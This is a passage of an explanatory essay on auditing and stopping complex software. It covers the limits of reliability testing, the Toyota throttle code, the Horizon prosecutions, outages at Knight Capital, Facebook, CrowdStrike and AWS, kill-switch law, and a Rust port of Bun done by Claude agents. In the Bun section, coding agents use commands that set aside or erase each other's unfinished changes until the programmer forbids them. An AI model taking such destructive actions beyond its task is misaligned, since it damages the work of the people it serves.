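The railway can therefore test its ticket machines to a useful standard over a weekend. An aircraft manufacturer can't do the same for flight controls, where engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, even if it met that target, would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

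Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take an average of 114 years. They noted that these systems are so expensive that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

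They also considered whether N-version programming, with its majority vote, could solve the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, any two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show a joint failure. The auditor would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

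Littlewood and Strigini looked at the same problem from the other direction and asked what a failure-free test allows someone to predict. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10 without failing is 99%. The chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 9% for another 10,000. An observer can justify more confidence only with other knowledge, for example that the program is very simple or that somebody has proved part of it correct.

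Testers can sometimes save time by running a program faster than it runs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which receive new readings ten or more times a second. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the auditor must then trust the simulation and the program that decides whether each output is right, and a fault in either could hide a fault in the software.

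Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can rule out a worse rate with 99% confidence by running about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is practical, and separate safety mechanisms can provide the rest of the protection. However, by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands.

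### Why a patch puts earlier evidence in doubt

All these calculations assume that the program stays the same, but a patch can change its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The railway's machines had charged students correctly for over a year before the free-travel patch made every student ticket wrong.

To be as confident as she was before the patch, the auditor needs good evidence that it added no fault. If she can only observe the program from outside, she has to run it for a long time again. Ruling out a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours takes 4,600 hours of testing. If the team releases a patch every week (168 hours), she needs 28 copies running day and night to finish before the next patch arrives. To rule out one failure per 100,000 hours, she needs about 2,700 copies.

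An auditor can sometimes keep old evidence after a patch. If separate hardware or a kernel such as seL4 keeps the fare rules apart from the card payments, most of the evidence about payments remains valid after a patch to the fares. The machine has to enforce that boundary. The fare rule and the college's bill both used the stored age, so any change to how the machine recorded ages made earlier tests of the bill out of date.

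Fixing faults also improves a program less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixes go wrong often enough that patching such a fault may do more harm than leaving it alone.

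### Two examinations of Toyota's engine software

In its 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers later reported that their cars had sped up on their own. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible, and NASA published its results in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

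Testing alone could not have settled the question. Owners reported such events about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused all of them, testers would have had to drive about 6.4 billion miles without an incident to rule out that rate with 99% confidence. NASA's engineers therefore read the code as well. They worked from April to August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled and agreed not to take any code away. They met Toyota's engineers four times a day and submitted more than 100 requests, which staff in Japan worked on overnight.

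The 2005 Camry's program had more than 280,000 lines. The engineers ran several automatic checkers on it because, NASA explained, different checkers give remarkably few of the same warnings. This suggests that another checker would have raised more. The engineers also built models of the main throttle functions and tested six cars whose owners had complained.

NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. Its engineers could imagine a malfunction in the main processor that would open the throttle and leave no error code, but found no path through the code that led to it. NASA added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". In the US Department of Transportation's announcement, NASA engineer Michael Kirsch said the agency had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. His statement was accurate,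 but people could easily mistake it for a finding that the electronics were safe.

Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in software built into machines, examined the code for lawyers suing Toyota. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), he described leading a team of seven engineers from January 2012. They had access to the code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. They also had the code for the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one. Barr said NASA had not received the monitor chip's code.

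Barr testified in 2013 in the case of a fatal crash in Oklahoma. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the main processor ran 24 tasks, and a single wrong bit in memory could stop one of them. One task, which the court called Task X, turned the pedal's position into a throttle command. It also contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so anything that stopped the task disabled them too. Engineers deliberately stopped Task X in a moving car. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, the throttle stayed open until the driver fully released the brake. Toyota's expert called the monitor chip's eventual reaction a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that nobody would design a fail-safe that required a driver to release the brake in an emergency.

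According to Barr, the disagreement came partly from what Toyota had told NASA. NASA's engineers believed that the main processor's memory corrected flipped bits, but Barr found that it did not. They also believed that the software kept a second copy of its critical values, but Barr found no copy of the throttle command. Toyota had told them that the stack, an area of memory that can corrupt neighbouring memory if it overflows, was at most 41% full, while Barr calculated 94%. An auditor who can't study everything has to accept some answers from the company, but she could have checked these separately. For instance, she could find out whether a chip corrects memory errors without studying 280,000 lines of code.

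NASA and Barr were also answering different questions. NASA looked for a defect that explained the owners' reports and didn't find one. Barr had to judge whether software had more likely than not caused one crash. Restarting the car had erased any direct evidence of what the software did, and he admitted he couldn't identify the specific defects with certainty. He argued partly by elimination, since inspectors had found no mechanical fault and no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal. Toyota's lawyers said the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, lists 150 feet of skid marks among the evidence that she had been braking with the throttle open. The jury found against Toyota.

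Barr's evidence that the protection had gaps is strong, because he could point to them in the code and show them in a car. His evidence about how often tasks stop in ordinary driving is much weaker, because his colleagues had stopped them deliberately. He noted that 24 tasks can fail in more than 16 million combinations (2²⁴), each in thousands of situations, which is far too many to test. His findings therefore contradict NASA's assumptions about the protection more than its main conclusion, which was only that the search had found no cause.

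Some of the most useful evidence at the trial required no understanding of the code. A Toyota manager said under oath that the company never received the monitor chip's source code from its supplier and didn't review its design. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy, reported testimony that the code also hadn't been peer reviewed. An auditor could have learned both in an afternoon of interviews. But NASA's audit was itself hard to check. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how NASA reached its conclusions.

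### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, whose contracts made them liable for missing money. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the till held less, the subpostmaster had to explain the difference or pay it.

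Software could create such a shortfall without anyone taking money. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 to a smaller branch. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 similar duplicates over the previous five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, but nobody had found the common cause.

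In English criminal trials, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome. Courts then went back to presuming that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. For a subpostmaster, that evidence was in the fault records of Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was usually also the prosecutor.

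Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial for theft in 2010. The prosecution told the jury that Horizon was robust and that she would have noticed a real computer problem. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Even if Horizon was usually right, that would have proved little about any one branch. Suppose 12,000 branches draw up accounts every month for 15 years, producing 2.16 million sets of accounts. If the software creates a false shortfall in only one in 10,000, there are 216 false shortfalls. Prosecutors bring cases only where money appears to be missing, so these errors are far more common among the accused than among branches in general. The court needed to know what share of unexplained shortfalls came from software, which can't be worked out from a low overall error rate alone.

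Led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He thought its 2010 replacement was better, but both versions had contained faults that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and such faults had caused them many times. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

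The experts in that case didn't have to understand all of Horizon. Much of the decisive evidence came from Fujitsu's lists of known errors and its support staff's notes, which described faults, the branches they affected and how long they lasted. The Post Office's expert argued statistically that faults were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, but the judge rejected the argument.

Courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them. Some of the accused went to prison, and many others lost their homes, savings or businesses. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, ruling that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. An act of Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

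A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams finished hearing evidence in December 2024. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm to the victims, and found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives. Williams left the question of who was responsible for a later volume. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the legal presumption that computers work properly. The consultation did not change the law, so defendants still had to produce some sign of a fault before prosecutors had to prove that a computer worked.

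A court can examine a disputed shortfall without auditing the whole system. It can compare the branch's accounts with records that the software didn't produce, such as receipts for cash deliveries, and require the supplier to hand over its list of known faults. In Dalmellington, someone who knew that only £8,000 had left the branch could tell, without seeing any code, that the record of £32,000 was wrong.

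### Tracing personal data at Meta

A system can also produce correct results while doing something an auditor would want to know about. A social network may show a user the right page while using her phone number for a purpose she never agreed to. To find out, someone has to trace the number through the company's systems.

In April 2022 the news site Motherboard published a document that privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business had written in 2021. They wrote, "We do not have an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the systems used data, so they couldn't confidently promise that the company would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared personal data to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can put back in the bottle.

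Facebook's parent company, Meta, replied that the document didn't describe its extensive processes and controls for complying with privacy law, so it was inaccurate to treat it as evidence of non-compliance. The engineers were also asking for a large investment, which gave them a reason to stress the problem. But Meta's reply didn't address what the engineers had written about where the data goes, because a company can have thorough procedures and still be unable to trace a telephone number through its systems.

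The Intercept reported similar testimony that September. An expert appointed by a US court had asked two of Meta's engineers where the company kept all the data it held about a user. One of them, Eugene Zarashaw, doubted that any single person could answer, and said it would take several teams just to trace the data on the advertising side. His colleague Steven Elia said the code was often its own design document. Meta responded that its systems were sophisticated and that it should be no surprise if no single engineer could answer every such question.

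That is a fair reply if the teams can answer together, and Zarashaw described a way to get an answer. But a promise never to use certain data for advertising covers every program that could receive the data. If 50 teams each check their own programs and one overlooks a copy, the promise is false.

Data also changes form as it moves. The ticket software turns a date of birth into an age and the age into a fare. A half fare reveals that the passenger is under 18 or a student, but a search for dates of birth in the sales records would find nothing. An auditor tracing data therefore has to decide which derived values count, and to find them she needs to understand the calculations that produce them.

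A company can make data easier to trace by labeling it at collection and having the system block uses that the label doesn't permit. Meta's engineers described such a system, called Policy Zones, in 2024, though their description isn't an independent test. An auditor could then concentrate on the labels and the mechanism that enforces them, but would still have to look for data that entered the system without a label.

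### What a list of components reveals

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. It is useful when someone discovers a fault in a widely used component. A fault made public in December 2021 let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j, a free component for recording events, to record a certain piece of text. Many organizations spent weeks finding out where they used Log4j, because it had often arrived inside another product. With complete lists of components, they could have searched for it in minutes.

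The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make such inventories compulsory from 11 December 2027, when its main requirements start to apply. The Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers won't have to publish the inventory, but authorities can ask to see it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

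The inventory must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components that a product uses directly. If a product uses 20 components and each of those uses ten others of its own, the product contains 220, but the manufacturer could meet the minimum by listing 20. Log4j was often at a lower level, so a minimal inventory would often have omitted it. Manufacturers can list everything, and the tools that generate inventories often do, but an auditor has to check whether the inventory she received goes beyond the top level.

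Even a complete inventory doesn't show what the components do. The dangerous behaviour in Log4j came from a feature its developers added deliberately in 2013, and for eight years an inventory would have shown only the name and version of a respected component. An inventory also wouldn't have helped with the railway's free student tickets, because that fault came from the railway's own code.

The reporting duty is similarly limited, because a manufacturer can report an attack only after noticing it, and the 24 hours start then. Both duties still help customers by shortening the time between the discovery of a fault and its repair, and neither requires anyone to understand the whole product.

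### Questions an auditor can answer without the whole

An auditor needs only one good example to prove that something exists. She can show that a program contains a particular fault, that Toyota's throttle command had no second copy, or that a telephone number reaches the advertising system, and these findings hold whatever the unread code contains. She can also check whether a team reviews its changes, a product includes a certain component, or a particular account agrees with independent records. With enough tests, she can put an upper limit on how often a program fails in ordinary use, provided the limit isn't very low and nobody patches the program in the meantime.

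It is much harder to verify that something never happens, for example that no fault can open the throttle or that nobody can alter a branch's accounts. Even with an AI to search the code, any part that is unread or misread could make such a claim false. The auditor can be more certain if a boundary limits how much of the code she has to understand. If only one program has permission to read dates of birth, for example, she can find out whether the college receives them by studying that program and the permissions.

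Finding a wrong result is also easier than finding out why a rule exists. The railway's auditor could take 100 tickets from last month's sales and work out each fare from the published price list. If 5% of the tickets went to students, her sample would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, and a single free student ticket would reveal the fault. If only one ticket in 50,000 is for a baby, she would have to check about 230,000 tickets to have a 99% chance of finding one, and she still wouldn't know why free travel starts at age 1.

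## Can such a system be changed or shut down safely?

An audit that uncovers a fault is useful only if someone can act on it. Once the railway knows that students are travelling free, it can repair the fare rule, return to an earlier version or stop selling student tickets until a programmer finds the cause. Although stopping takes more than a switch, it requires the least knowledge of the code, so it matters most for systems that nobody understands.

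### What a working stop requires

People can stop a system safely only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A person or a monitor notices the trouble in time.
2. Someone available at that moment has the authority to stop the system and knows when to use it.
3. The mechanism for stopping the system works even while the system is failing.
4. People know a safe state and can bring the system to it.
5. They can start the system again afterwards.

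Suppose that at two in the morning the railway's app starts charging passengers twice. The night operator notices, but she needs permission from a manager who is asleep. When he finally answers, she opens the page for suspending sales and finds that it runs on the same overloaded computers as the app. She could cut the power, but then passengers would lose the tickets stored in the app. She has also never restarted the whole service, and an operator will hesitate to stop a system she doubts she can restart.

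If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the stop works 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The conditions are often not independent, because the fault that makes a stop necessary can also disable the monitor or the switch.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million. The official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

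A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

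In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. Like the railway's age of 0, the flag now had two meanings, depending on which code read it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. Nobody noticed the mistake during the staged installation, presumably because orders with the flag didn't arrive until the programme was about to start.

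Knight had a chance to notice the fault before it cost anything. Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. SMARS sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that included trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order, but they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

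Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and nobody had been told when to stop SMARS. The firm relied mainly on its technicians, who looked for the cause while the program kept trading. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight also lacked an automatic mechanism to stop the orders, although such a mechanism wouldn't have required any knowledge of Power Peg. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second for 45 minutes, so a limit that blocked further orders could have taken effect almost at once. Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would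 also have exposed the fault, since 212 went in and millions came out.

The technicians then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg, while orders with the flag kept arriving. If the eight servers shared these orders equally, the proportion handled incorrectly rose from one eighth to all of them. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle what the system now receives, and the technicians couldn't judge that without knowing what was causing the fault.

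Disconnecting SMARS and cancelling its open orders would have been safe at any time, but wouldn't have undone the trades already made. Restarting was a much smaller problem for Knight than the loss, which left it short of the capital that regulators require. Its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July.

Knight had received a milder warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

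The case partly supports critics such as Weizenbaum, because a forgotten part of an old program caused the loss. But people who didn't understand the program could have kept the loss small with a working limit and an instruction to disconnect before investigating.

### When the repair tools fail too

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. The outage was obvious immediately, and Facebook's engineers had the authority to fix it, but they couldn't reach the machines.

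Facebook (2021) explained that the outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess the capacity of the network linking its data centres disconnected all of them. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a fault.

A protective mechanism then spread the damage. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, it stops announcing itself to the internet so that traffic goes to a healthy site instead. This time every site lost contact, so they all stopped announcing themselves, and nobody's computer could find Facebook.

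The engineers couldn't connect in the normal way, and the separate emergency network was down as well. Many of their diagnostic tools failed too, because they needed the missing name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. It took them time to get inside, and then to work on the machines, which Facebook had made hard to modify even with physical access.

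Restarting was also risky. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all users could have overloaded the electrical systems or crashed the services again. Facebook's engineers increased the load gradually. They had practised this in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire network.

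Facebook considered better daily security worth a slower recovery, and the two do conflict, because emergency access that bypasses the usual protections would also be useful to an attacker. But the emergency network didn't give engineers the independent access they needed, and a company can discover such a problem in advance by trying to make a repair with the main network switched off.

### When withdrawing an update isn't enough

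The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a bad update on 19 July 2024, only 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, the update had crashed Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's software monitors a computer for signs of an attack, and frequent updates specify which patterns it looks for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of update could refer to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and the first four releases, the rule for the 21st piece was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for it. The update of 19 July was the first to require a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. The tool that checked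 updates had missed the mistake because it was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It treated the pattern updates as data and sent them out without either precaution. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

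CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows why withdrawing the bad file didn't repair the crashed computers. A computer that had received the file could load it again after restarting and crash again. Some stayed on long enough to download the corrected file, so CrowdStrike recommended restarting them with a network cable attached. On others, someone had to delete the bad file by hand. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints* gives the steps, which include starting the computer in a restricted mode and, if the disk is encrypted, entering a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, a million such repairs would take 250,000 hours.

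The number of connected machines returned to its normal range only by 29 July, ten days after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. The company had noticed the problem and stopped distributing the update fairly quickly, but the damaged computers could not return to a safe state without help. A program that keeps its last working file and goes back to it after a failed start could do so. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

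### Why an overload can outlast its cause

A system sometimes stays down after engineers repair the original fault. In 2021, Nathan Bronson and three colleagues named this condition metastable failure. A temporary problem overloads the system, and the overload creates enough extra work to sustain itself after the problem has gone.

Suppose the railway's computers can handle 300 requests a second and passengers send 200. If the app gets no answer within two seconds, it gives up and tries again, up to three attempts in all. One evening the database freezes for a minute. Every attempt fails, so the app sends

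200 × 3 = 600 requests a second,

and by the end of the minute about 36,000 requests are waiting. The database then recovers completely. But at 300 requests a second, the computers need two minutes to work through the queue, and by the time they answer a request, the app has given up on it and sent another. The computers run at full speed and all their work is useless. Meanwhile, the queue grows by 300 requests a second, although the passengers' own demand is only two thirds of what the computers can handle.

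Waiting doesn't help, because nothing is broken, so the operators have to interrupt the cycle. They can switch off the repeated attempts, which reduces the load to 200 requests a second and clears the 36,000 waiting requests in six minutes. They can turn passengers away until fewer than 100 a second get through, so that three attempts each add up to fewer than 300 requests a second. They can also restart the computers to empty the queue, preferably while limiting new requests so that it doesn't fill up again.

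Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of a program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other. The slower copy checked that its list of addresses was current, but the check was out of date by the time it installed the list. The faster copy then deleted the list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automatic system couldn't repair this, and engineers restored the addresses by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

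EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover fully. It can start a new virtual server only on a physical machine for which it holds a lease, a record it must renew every few minutes. It couldn't renew leases without DynamoDB, so they gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management program tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue.

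AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, which cleared the queue. EC2 regained all its leases within 75 minutes of that step. A backlog of network settings then delayed new servers for another five hours, and the engineers removed the last limits in the early afternoon.

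According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, the technology news site *The Register* blamed the departure of employees who knew the systems well. Naur would have found that plausible, but the missing procedure is a sufficient explanation, since even a veteran may never have seen every lease in a region expire.

In all three outages, an automatic mechanism failed to prevent the damage or made it worse, and AWS recovered partly by switching automation off. One of its monitors had been removing healthy servers from use because their network settings arrived late. Engineers disabled the automatic removal, and the capacity came back. AWS also turned off the faulty address program worldwide until it could be corrected. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) describes a similar response, in which the company switched off a system that automatically corrected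 settings and let users return slowly. A part that only adjusts a system is often easier to stop than the system itself, because the last good settings can stay in place for a while.

### Whether old systems can be replaced

Weizenbaum claimed that people can neither substantially change an old patched system nor abandon it. Government computing is a good place to test this, because agencies have kept some programs since the 1960s.

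In a July 2025 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 old systems most in need of modernization. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO had published a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by 2025 agencies had finished modernizing only a few of them. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80% goes to running and maintaining existing systems.

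These figures support the claim that old systems are hard to abandon, but not that nobody can change them. The US tax service still keeps individual taxpayers' records in a system from the 1960s, and programmers alter it every year because Congress keeps changing the tax rules. Several projects to replace it have failed or fallen far behind schedule. GAO chose the systems most in need of modernization, so we can't tell from its lists how often replacement succeeds in general.

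Companies have replaced systems of comparable importance. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core banking software between 2008 and 2013, moving its products across in stages. The project succeeded, but it cost about A$1.1 billion, nearly twice the original budget. The British bank TSB instead moved about five million customers to a new system over a single weekend in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

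In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky gave a warning similar to Weizenbaum's, arguing that a company should never rewrite its software from scratch (recalled in Willison, 2026). Old code looks ugly partly because it contains years of small corrections, which a team loses when it starts again. The railway's limit of ages 1 to 4 is one such correction. A new programmer would probably write "under 5", and if she also kept recording students' ages as 0, they would travel free again.

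### How tests made the Bun port possible

A port moves a program to another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig, in which programmers must themselves make sure that the program releases each piece of memory exactly once. Bun's developers kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing this. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

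In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a year to port Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust, and could make no other improvements during that time. He ported them in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within two minutes, the coding agents were disrupting one another's work with commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes. Sumner forbade those commands and divided the work among four groups of 16 agents. Two more agents reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found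 code that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same memory twice.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating Bun into Rust took about two days, and none of the translated code worked at first. The AI agents took about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors, then corrected the program until it passed Bun's existing tests.

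Those tests contain about a million assertions, each of which checks one result. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run on Bun like any user's program, so they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. A test that checks whether a file contains a certain word works the same way on the Zig version and the Rust version. The tests served as a specification that a machine could apply thousands of times, so the agents could find out whether they had preserved a behaviour without asking anyone what it was for.

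Early results were good. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found the number of a Bun version not yet officially released in his own copy of Claude Code, which he took as convincing evidence of the switch. In a test by the software company Prisma, the old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory, while the new one peaked at about 118. These checks cover a few uses over a few months, so they can't rule out rare faults.

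The Bun port disproves the strongest reading of Weizenbaum's claim, since people replaced half a million lines of a program that many others depended on. But Bun was about five years old, its original author was in charge, and it had a million tests. Most owners of a 40-year-old system have neither the original author nor that many tests.

Engineers can build some of the tests by recording what the old system does. The railway could feed last year's three million ticket requests to the old and new software and investigate every difference. If one request in 50,000 is for a baby, the test would include about 60 of them, even if nobody had thought to test tickets for babies. The railway would also have to run the college's monthly bill and the yearly report on passengers' ages on both systems.

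Such tests preserve the old mistakes too, including the babies' half fares. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's design and left most of the tidying for later, which made the comparison easier. A port of this kind can remove an outdated language or a whole class of memory faults, but it doesn't reveal why the rules were written.

### What the law requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. Since July 2011, the US market access rule has required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department had concluded that its controls met the rule. Its chief executive signed the required annual certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought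 under the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to have controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

EU law is more explicit. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately, an ability known in the rules as "kill functionality". They must also monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Each firm writes its own policy for using the kill function.

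Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who receives public benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

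| Condition for a stop | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | Automatic checks before orders leave | Live monitoring, alerts within five seconds | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies; no time limit |
| Authority | Chief executive certifies the controls each year | Compliance staff must be able to reach whoever can cancel orders | Overseers must be able to override or interrupt the system |
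| Mechanism | Blocks orders above set limits | Cancels all open orders at once | Stop button or similar procedure |
| Safe state | Not defined | No open orders, plus a plan for remaining positions | Required but not defined |
| Restart | Not covered | Left to each firm's continuity plan | Not covered |

None of these laws specifies when someone must stop a system. Knight's technicians had no such instruction, and without one, a firm that has a kill function can still spend 45 minutes looking for the cause of a problem. The laws also don't explicitly require the shutdown mechanism to work when the system around it has failed. Facebook's emergency network didn't work in that situation.

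Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. In continually patched software, a single patch rarely changes the design much, but 200 together may, and the owner has to decide which one makes the change significant.

The safe state is the hardest part to specify in general terms. If a benefits office halts an AI system that has been rejecting valid claims, it prevents more wrong decisions but delays payments to other claimants. The halt is safe only if enough employees still know how to assess claims by hand, and Article 14 doesn't require the office to keep such staff.

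## What happens to human understanding when AI writes the patches?

The railway's first programmer knew why a student's age was 0 because she had put the 0 there. When a coding agent writes the patch, the person responsible learns about it only by specifying, reading and testing it, and she can approve it after doing little of that.

### How much code AI writes

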